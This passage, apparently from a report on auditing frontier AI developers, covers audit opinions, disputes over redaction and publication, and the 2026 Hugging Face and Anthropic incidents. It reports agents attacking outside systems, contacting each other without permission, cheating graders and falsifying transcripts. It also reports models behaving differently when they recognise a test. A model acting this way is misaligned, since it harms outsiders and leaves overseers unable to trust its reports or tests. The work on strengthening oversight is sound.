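
### Factual checks and disagreements

Before auditors issue a report, they normally let managers check the facts, because managers know their own systems and will catch real mistakes. For example, if 30 of the 200 test requests went to a server that the company had already retired, the auditors should correct the number. ISA 705 requires financial auditors who expect to modify an opinion to tell the board why and show it the intended wording.

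Checking the facts with managers becomes a problem when they use the check to negotiate the rating. The auditors can reduce this risk by sending managers the facts before the rating, asking for evidence with each proposed change and recording every change they make. Managers can propose corrections to a finding such as "the logs missed 118 requests", but the auditors should change a rating of "unsatisfactory" only if the corrected facts no longer meet the thresholds that the board approved in January.

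Some disagreements will remain even when the facts are accepted. The head of engineering might still argue that slower responses would drive customers to less careful competitors. Under the IIA's standards, auditors and managers who disagree about recommendations or action plans follow a set procedure in which each side explains its position. The sensible outcome here is to print the head of engineering's reply verbatim beside the finding and leave the rating unchanged. The directors can then judge the argument, which is about business strategy as much as safety.

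### Escalating a risk that management accepts

Managers may also agree with a finding but decide to do nothing. If the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's appetite or tolerance allows, Standard 11.5 of the Global Internal Audit Standards requires them to discuss it with senior management. If senior management does not resolve the matter, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. The auditor is not responsible for resolving the risk.

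Suppose the chief technology officer plans to wait until new servers arrive in September 2027 to restore full logging. The chief audit executive objects that the cyberattack risk would stay above the board's limit for another nine months. The chief executive sides with the chief technology officer, so the matter goes to the board in January. The board could order an immediate repair, restrict business accounts until September, or raise its limit.

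The board has the power to raise the limit, but doing so could not improve the opinion for 2026, because the auditors judged that year against the limit then in force. The new limit would apply to 2027, and the opinion for that year should disclose that the board relaxed the limit after an unfavourable result.

Standard 11.5 works best when the organisation bears the risk itself. A retailer's board that accepts a high risk of stock theft is risking its shareholders' money, but an AI developer's board that accepts a high risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is mostly risking other people's safety. Under the standard, the auditor can escalate the matter no further than the board. A law could give the auditor a further step, such as a duty to tell a regulator, but auditors who reported outside the organisation on their own initiative could breach their duty of confidentiality.

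### Annual opinions in the UK public sector

Internal auditors in the British public sector have long given overall opinions, and the choice is no longer left to each board. Since April 1, 2025, these auditors have followed the IIA's global standards together with an Application Note from the Internal Audit Standards Advisory Board. The note requires the chief audit executive to prepare an overall conclusion at least once a year, according to the UK's *Government Functional Standard GovS 009* (2025). The government standard lets the auditor base this conclusion on engagements "and other activities", which can include what they learned outside formal audits.

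Central government auditors commonly use four ratings. "Substantial" means that governance, risk management and control are adequate and effective, and "moderate" means that they need some improvement. "Limited" means that significant weaknesses could make them inadequate, and "unsatisfactory" means that fundamental weaknesses have already made them inadequate or probably will. None of these ratings is meant for cases where evidence is missing, so an auditor in the same position as the example developer's auditor would have to explain the gap in words.

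Most of these opinions come from the Government Internal Audit Agency. In 2024–25, it had the equivalent of 471 full-time staff, who carried out 1,500 audits for 15 departments and 130 other public bodies (*Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*, 2025). That averages about ten audits per organisation, close to the eight units in the example developer's plan, although a large department will have many more than a small agency. The agency also publishes its chief executive's opinion on risk and control across the whole of government, which is one level above the opinions on individual organisations.

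The head of internal audit answers to the organisation's accounting officer, usually the permanent head of the department. The accounting officer is accountable to Parliament for how the organisation uses public money, and one who ignores an unfavourable opinion may later have to defend that choice to a committee of MPs. The chief executive of a private AI developer faces no similar scrutiny unless a regulator or legislature asks for the opinion.

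A lack of evidence has prevented Britain's external public auditor from giving an overall opinion on the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies. In November 2024, Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, disclaimed an opinion on the accounts for 2022–23, the first time this had happened. Only about one in ten English local authorities had supplied audited figures, because of a long backlog in local audits. The government responded by setting legal deadlines for local auditors to finish their work or disclaim. This cleared much of the backlog, but partly by producing hundreds of local disclaimers, and Davies disclaimed again the following year.

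A deadline can force auditors to report without enough evidence to form an opinion. If a law required an overall opinion on an AI developer every year but management could still refuse access, auditors might issue a disclaimer every year, and everyone might learn to ignore it.

### Pressure to soften findings

Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half said that someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and about half said they had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. These are the auditors' own accounts, and some will have refused, so the figures don't show how many reports were changed. A manager may also have been right that a finding was wrong. Even so, many of these executives would have recognised the example developer's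 experience with unit G.

Pressure on auditors can be indirect. The Government Internal Audit Agency finished moving to a model funded by client fees in 2024–25, and it reports a score of 8.22 out of 10 for whether senior civil servants would recommend its audit services. Asking clients whether the work was useful is sensible, but an agency that depends on their fees and publishes their satisfaction has some reason to avoid annoying them. X replaced the only auditor that had reached negative conclusions on systemic risk under the Digital Services Act.

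Fear of losing access can have the same effect on outside evaluators of AI as fear of losing a client. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argues in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody tells them so.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives direct evidence of this. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, as Reuters reported.

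The assessors deserve credit for disclosing this, and others may feel the same pressure without mentioning it. Their worry is reasonable, because no law obliged OpenAI to give them access. But a reader can't tell how the report would have read without it. "Emphasis" and "tone" matter a good deal in an overall opinion, because the difference between "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory" may be one of emphasis.

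A chief audit executive can make it easier to detect when an opinion has been softened by giving the board's audit committee the first draft and the final version, with a list of the changes and who asked for each. The IIA's standards already require chief audit executives to tell the board about interference with the scope, performance or communication of their work. Comparing drafts helps with milder cases, such as a polite suggestion that nobody would call interference.

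### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

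Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

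Later in October, Anthropic set out three tiers of partnership with different publication rights, as described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public | – |
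| Third | Similar to the second | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards.

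Anthropic's right to approve first-tier evaluators' reports is understandable, because a new partner might publish something dangerous by mistake. But readers never see the reports Anthropic declines to approve, so the favourable ones that do appear are weaker evidence than they look. A chief audit executive relying on a first-tier evaluator should ask for everything it wrote, including unpublished drafts. The prospect of promotion to a higher tier gives the evaluator another reason to be agreeable, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

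The arrangement for METR is much closer to how auditors work. Managers can correct facts and protect secrets, but they don't control the conclusion. An opinion column in Financial Express similarly argues that correcting facts is not editorial control and that a dispute over wording should not stop a finding from being reported.

### Redactions that hide the evidence

An assessor may control its conclusions but still be unable to show readers why they should believe them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, found that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations,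 so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision to redact in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

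Both halves of his argument could be true, which makes it hard to assess from outside. A redaction that protects the public from an arms race may also protect the company's lead over its rivals, and Anthropic judged the trade-off in its own case. Financial Express's columnist would have an independent reviewer with security expertise decide instead. This seems a better arrangement for disputed redactions, though someone would have to find a reviewer whom both sides trust and who has no stake in another laboratory.

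Investors rarely object to financial auditors keeping their working papers confidential. They can rely on the opinion because auditors largely agree on how to test accounts. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether people could lose control of AI has not reached that stage, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether advanced systems would try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

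Her argument is stronger for some parts of an overall opinion than for others. A reader can believe that 118 of 200 test requests left no record without seeing the raw logs, but the conclusion that a model is unlikely to sabotage its successors depends on a contested interpretation of the evidence, and a reader who can't see that evidence loses most of the grounds for accepting it.

METR's reports show a workable way to disclose redactions. For its pilot report on internal AI use, METR let companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control. METR stated in the summary that, except where noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It could not give the same assurance for the Anthropic assessment in November. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, with Anthropic's stated reason,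 and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Redaction differs from refused access. When management kept the example developer's auditors out of unit G, the auditors lacked evidence, so the gap could affect their opinion. If they examine unit G next year and the company removes the details from the public version of the report, their opinion will rest on full evidence and need no qualification, but outsiders will be less able to check it. If a report describes both as "confidentiality restrictions", readers cannot tell which one happened.

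The directors should always receive the full text. The example developer has a good reason to keep part of it from the public for a while, because the specimen opinion tells attackers that business accounts are poorly logged. The public version could replace "business accounts" with "some accounts" and add a note:

> At the company's request, we have removed details that would help an attacker exploit an unrepaired fault. We agreed to each removal. These details support our conclusion on monitoring, and the board has the full text. We will publish them once we have tested the repair, or explain by June 30, 2027 why we still cannot.

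## Whether auditors can judge systems that are hard to inspect

Redacting a public report doesn't change the evidence auditors have. But if the methods for testing AI models are as unsettled as Cotra argues, auditors may lack good evidence even when a company shows them everything it has.

An auditor who finds a wrong payment in a payroll program can trace it to a line of code. Auditors can't do this with a large AI model, because it consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted until the model's answers scored well, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it acts as it does. They therefore have to rely on tests. But a model may behave differently when people give it tasks and tools that the testers never tried, and it may behave differently during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. An auditor who reported that the risks were within the board's limits would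 then be guessing, and the board would trust the guess more because an auditor had signed it.

### Explaining what a model did

OpenAI had the models, the training records and the agents' chains of thought when it investigated why its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Even so, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several of the causes only as likely ones. OpenAI believes that agents began contacting one another without permission because training had taught them to work in teams when they were allowed to. It also found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

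The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so auditors could not fit one into an ordinary audit.

A chain of thought is the closest thing auditors have to a view of a model's motives. In this incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, the models wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. OpenAI later ran its monitoring software over the records and found that it flagged the agents' activity very effectively.

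This may not last. In an assessment of its own models' cyber incidents, Anthropic warned that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. The warning was about monitoring in general, which includes reading chains of thought. But METR had already pointed out, in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, that a model might pursue a bad goal without writing anything down.

The records can also be unreliable. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records, and an auditor would have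 to settle this before relying on either.

### What tests can predict

Evaluators admit that their tests often fail to predict how models will behave in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings where researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when testers evaluate systems of several agents acting together instead of a single model.

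Anthropic audited its models before release, but some of them later gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic concedes that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests may well detect the behaviour if it recurs, but the next failure could look different. In separate research, Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri, one of its tools for measuring alignment, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

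A model's behavior can depend heavily on the setting in which it is tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often models attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its public products. A test of the public product could therefore have made a model look safe while OpenAI was running it internally without those protections.

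Test results are even harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "realism win rate", a measure of how hard it is to tell test transcripts from real use. An auditor could ask a developer for this figure alongside its test results.

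Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

Tests are still worth having, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that they are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task.

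### Auditing the company instead of the model

An overall opinion concerns risk management, so auditors have to establish whether the developer looks for dangerous behaviour, limits the harm that behaviour could do and responds when something goes wrong. They can check much of this using ordinary evidence. A bank's auditors can check whether it stayed within its lending limits without knowing why each borrower defaulted. Safety auditors can likewise check whether an alert about an agent reached somebody with the power to stop the agent, without knowing why it acted as it did.

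Auditors can do this kind of work for most of the example developer's units. They can time the response to a practice incident (unit D), compare release decisions with the evidence managers had (unit E) and try to open files they shouldn't be able to open (unit F). For monitoring (unit C), they found that the logs missed over half of the test requests. That finding doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works.

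Auditors can also assess how the company handles what it doesn't know about its models. If nobody can predict what a model will do, a careful developer needs safeguards that still work when the model misbehaves, and a rule for stopping work when there is no longer enough evidence that continuing is safe. Auditors can check whether both exist and whether anyone has tested them.

### Controls that depend on a model's behaviour

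This answer is weaker for capability evaluation (unit A) and output classifiers (unit B). A capability evaluation tests a model, and a classifier is usually an AI model itself, so auditors who assess them still face the uncertainty they hoped to avoid.

Suppose the auditors send 300 harmful requests to the classifiers, which block all of them. If the 300 were a random sample of attackers' requests, the auditors could be 95 per cent confident that the classifiers miss less than about 1 per cent of such requests. But attackers look for requests that nobody has tested. The calculation covers only requests like those in the sample, and a larger sample of the same kind would not change that.

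Test results can also mislead auditors if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves on 2 per cent of real tasks and the auditors give it 300 realistic ones. If it recognises none of them as tests, it has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing all 300. If it recognises 90 per cent of them and behaves perfectly on those, that chance rises to about 55 per cent. Auditors therefore need to know how realistic the tests were as well as how many the model passed.

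Auditors' own tools can also be hard to inspect. The AI agents that analysed transcripts for METR's Hugging Face investigation ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an action was malicious.

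For units A and B, auditors can still conclude that staff ran the required tests, that the methods were among the best available and that managers acted on the results. They cannot conclude from this that a risk is within the board's limit if the limit depends on models behaving in use as they do in tests. The example developer's board asked about both compliance and adequacy. Even in a good year, its chief audit executive might give reasonable assurance that staff followed the framework but only limited assurance, or none, that it was adequate.

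Auditors need less evidence for an unfavourable opinion than for a favourable one. The missing logs are enough to show that monitoring failed, and the auditors don't have to predict what any model would do.

### What each kind of access can support

Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors may need into four kinds. Each kind supports a stronger claim than the one above it in the table, provided the auditors also have the earlier kinds.

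| Information | Examples | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | The company has assigned responsibility and adopted rules | Whether the rules are workable |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | The control is well designed | Whether staff use it |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Staff carried out the procedure in the cases examined | Whether the technical parts worked |
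| Technical | Logs, configurations, test results, model weights | The control worked on the systems and dates tested | What happens in conditions nobody tested |

Auditors can answer some narrow questions using only information about a developer's procedures. Before OpenAI released its model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model to have dangerous capabilities. METR made recommendations from the documentation alone, without testing the model or seeing its weights. Its review supports conclusions about OpenAI's method, but not about how dangerous the model was.

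Operational information shows whether staff do what the documents describe. Gomez and colleagues cite the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, where operational audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who had read only the procedures could have written a favourable report.

Technical information is the hardest to share safely because it can include the model weights. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research examine the internal chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini. Auditors can also work in a "clean room", a controlled environment that they can't take data out of. If the company still can't give auditors technical access, Gomez and colleagues recommend that internal audit offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects its conclusions.

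Suppose the example developer's management had sent the auditors its policy and an organisation chart in response to the dispute over unit G (internal use of unreleased models). The auditors could then have reported that a policy existed and named the person responsible. They would still have had no evidence about whether staff misused the models, so the unit should have stayed unrated.

When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, and they cite ISA 705 in support. But under that standard, auditors respond to missing evidence with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, which leaves open whether anything is wrong. Treating a refusal as proof of weak controls would put more pressure on management but make the opinion less accurate.

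### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an outside audit. The levels differ in how long the audit lasts, what auditors see and how much they take on trust. The last column gives the forecasts Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors assume | What they could conclude | Readiness |
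|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Testing found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; logs, safety cases, decision records and interviews across departments | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Early to mid-2026 |
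| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it was trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

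They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 audit provides little information about the company as a whole, so it could contribute to an overall opinion but not support one alone. An AAL-2 audit comes closer to supporting one, because its auditors compare policies with practice and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They could still miss problems in areas they didn't sample, and a company determined to hide a training run would probably succeed.

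The upper levels need technology that is not ready. To rule out hidden training runs, auditors must account for all the company's computing power, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically difficult to do well. AAL-3 also needs automatic systems that detect changes to a model or its safeguards. For AAL-4, auditors would have to verify the chips themselves, sometimes by destroying samples to look for tampering, and governments would probably have to take part. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have laid some of the groundwork by trying software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in production.

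Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest far more than that in evaluation. The lower estimates may be optimistic, though, since METR used about $400,000 in free credits to run AI models during its Hugging Face investigation alone.

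That investigation does not clearly fit one level. Its six days on site suggest AAL-1 at most, but the investigators saw more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The embedded assessments that followed are closer to AAL-2. AAL-3 requires that assessors have authority to examine any system or decision and that someone other than the company pays them. OpenAI's assessors lack that authority, and Accenture's present arrangement with Anthropic does not meet the payment requirement.

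The AAL scale mainly measures how well an audit protects against a dishonest or careless company, and it is less useful for models that nobody understands. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. An honest developer could give auditors everything they asked for, and both could still be wrong about the model.

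### What an audit could have found in summer 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 allow a rough test of how much an organisational audit can achieve. OpenAI's two reports give this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know of the message board or understand its significance.
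- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. OpenAI made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
- Between July 11 and 13, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

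The public disclosure came only two days after the alert, so most of the delay was due to failing to notice the attack. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on July 16.

Anthropic's failures, by contrast, were three incidents in which models running without cyber safeguards reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The letter from Rep. Casar's office says the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported the incidents a week later.

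The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap, in which Anthropic's classifiers for blocking bioweapon content did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

| Control failure | Could an audit have found it in advance? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's May warning did not reach the right leaders | Probably | Follow earlier warnings from the first report to a decision |
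| Staff let the run continue after the June alert | In part | Auditors could find unclear rules on stopping a run, but not foresee one bad decision |
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations | Yes | Compare a list of everything that runs models with a list of what the monitors cover |
| Anthropic's classifiers did not cover contractors | Yes | Make the same comparison for classifiers |
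| An outside test environment had an internet connection | Yes, if the audit included suppliers | Check the connection before testing begins |
| Nobody noticed Anthropic's April incident for three months | Probably | Ask who reviews test transcripts, and how soon |
| Agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about | Probably not | Auditors could still question why so much depended on one shared service |
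| Agents joined in an attack they recognised as outside their task | Probably not | Anthropic's specialists missed comparable behaviour in their own models |

Most of the failures an audit could have found involve coverage or communication, and an auditor can find these without a theory of how models think. The fault in the test environment is a partial exception, because an auditor who looked only at Anthropic's own systems would have missed it. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a check for unintended connections would have found nothing wrong.

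The incidents also illustrate what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, or auditing a company's most visible system and missing a riskier one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An audit of ChatGPT could have been thorough and favourable without examining that prototype.

The questions in the table were chosen with hindsight. An auditor in April would have had hundreds of possible questions and no reason to ask exactly these. Time was also short, because the late-May warning came only about six weeks before the attack. An audit in February could have found the gap in monitoring coverage but not the warning, which did not yet exist.

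Auditors also need to be cautious because OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence about its own control failures. METR's investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings, but it draws on OpenAI's technical report, so it is not a second source. OpenAI's summary says that some early signals "should" have led to an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says "could". An auditor would have to decide whether staff broke a rule or the company had no clear rule.

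OpenAI also says that if its monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is about the late-August system, after OpenAI had revised and expanded its monitoring. Auditors would want to run the June version on the same records before accepting that coverage was the only problem.

Auditors can test some of the repairs more easily than they could have predicted the attack. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can trigger a practice alert at night and time the response. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Auditors can check whether testers follow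 the rules and what the engineers have done. They would find it much harder to confirm that new alignment training has made either company's models less likely to attack outsiders.

### The danger of false reassurance

A favourable opinion could do harm if people relied on it more than the evidence justified. Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* makes this objection to a proposal from the non-profit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to check that developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from legal liability. Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost while enforcing the minimum the government allows.

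Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from giving top ratings to risky loans. Any penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl notes that buyers of AI may not demand strict verification either, since they wouldn't bear all the losses from a disaster. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods.

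A reader of the article added that the agencies could at least read all the loan records, while an AI auditor can certify only the part of a model that current tools can inspect.

Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits, outsiders have to rely on what companies say about themselves. Publishing more would not fully solve this, because some details are legitimately secret and others need an expert to interpret them. They share some of Scholl's concerns and warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. To prevent this, they want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, research into other ways of paying for audits, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors.

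Scholl's comparison of AI audits to credit ratings from 2007 is hard to dismiss without those safeguards, which would make the two much less alike. The White House accord sets no independence standards for auditors, so his warning applies more strongly to it than to the system Brundage and colleagues describe.

The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act give each side some support. Nearly all the first-year reports were negative even though platforms pay their auditors, which counts against Scholl's argument. But the auditors faulted platforms far more often on routine duties, such as sending notices on time, than on the open-ended duties concerning systemic risk.

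An AI developer's auditors could make the same retreat, by being strict about paperwork and generous about whether the model tests mean anything. They can guard against this by stating the two conclusions separately. If the example developer repaired its monitoring and had a better year, its opinion might include these sentences:

> We have reasonable assurance that staff ran the safety tests the framework requires and acted on the results, but we give no assurance that the models behave in use as they did in those tests.

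The company would find it difficult to advertise that as proof that its models are safe.

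## How long an opinion holds when the systems change

Suppose the example developer's chief audit executive signs the opinion for 2026 on January 20, 2027. Some of the evidence is almost a year old by then. The auditors examined capability evaluation in February and the classifiers in March, and the company then released new models in April, August and November. A customer who reads the opinion in the summer of 2027 will want to know how well the company is managing its risks at that time, but the auditors have not examined that period.

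### A period, a date and a forecast

The example developer's board asked for an opinion covering the whole calendar year, so a fault that lasted from February to May would count against the company even if engineers had repaired it in June. Under the PCAOB's Auditing Standard 2201, American auditors instead judge a company's financial controls as of the last day of its financial year. A company that repairs a broken control in September, and runs it long enough for the auditors to test it, can still get a clean opinion in December.

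Auditors don't forecast whether the controls will work next year, and in reports under the American standard they warn readers that controls may become inadequate when conditions change.

Readers probably treat many audit opinions as forecasts, and some rules encourage them to. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that this assumes the tool behaves much the same all year.

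*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in research. In a non-random sample of 40 publications, the newest model named was typically about nine months old on the day of publication. The paper suggests separating historical measurements from inferences about the present. "The classifiers blocked our test requests in March 2026" will still be true in ten years, but a reader may learn little from it about the classifiers in use by then.

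### Thirteen launches in a year

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) together list 13 model launches from November 24, 2025, to November 9, 2026, counting models launched together as one. The launches were 29 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from six to 73 days. Seven of the 13 were new versions of the top line available to the public, which was Opus until June and Fable afterwards. Those seven were about 58 days apart on average.

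Over the same period, Anthropic issued at least five new versions of its safety framework, with changes of varying importance. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who had checked the biological evaluations in February would then have had to ask whether the results still applied to the revised threshold.

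An opinion issued once a year would therefore have to cover 13 launches, and its evidence would keep aging while people used it. The example developer's February audit supports an opinion that will not be replaced until January 2028, when the audit will be 23 months old. At Anthropic's pace, about two dozen launches would have followed the audit by then.

An auditor who follows only launches would miss other changes that matter. On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5 until July 1. On October 7, Anthropic limited which web pages agents in one of its products could open, to reduce the risk of data theft.

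A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Facchini asked language models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Given identical prompts, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but its overall pattern of bias had changed. A preference for founders with French names seemed to have disappeared, though no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only the way it ran the model.

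The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 of Facchini's test runs, across models from five companies. The general result therefore stayed accurate for longer than the measurements of any one model. Safety auditors might find that a conclusion about a weakness common to all of a developer's models also stays accurate for longer than a precise figure for one of them.

Facchini is mainly concerned with customers, who may get anything from no notice to six months' notice when a provider changes or retires a model. A developer's internal auditors are better placed because they can ask for the company's own record of every change.

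### The example developer's evidence in December

By the end of the year, the auditors have to decide how much of each unit's evidence still applies.

| Unit | Audited | Releases since | Evidence at year end | What would update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Capability evaluation | February | Three | Lapsed as evidence of what current models can do; the high finding stands | An audit of the November model's evaluation |
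| B. Output classifiers | March | Three | Lapsed | New attacks on the current classifiers |
| C. Monitoring after release | May | Two | Current on logging; needs an update on alert delays | Alert records from June to December |
| D. Incident response | July | Two | Needs an update | A practice incident involving the November model |
| E. Release decisions | September | One | Still counts | The file on the November decision |
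| F. Model-weight security | June | Two | Needs an update | A check on who can reach the newest weights |
| G. Internal use of unreleased models | Never | – | None | Access |
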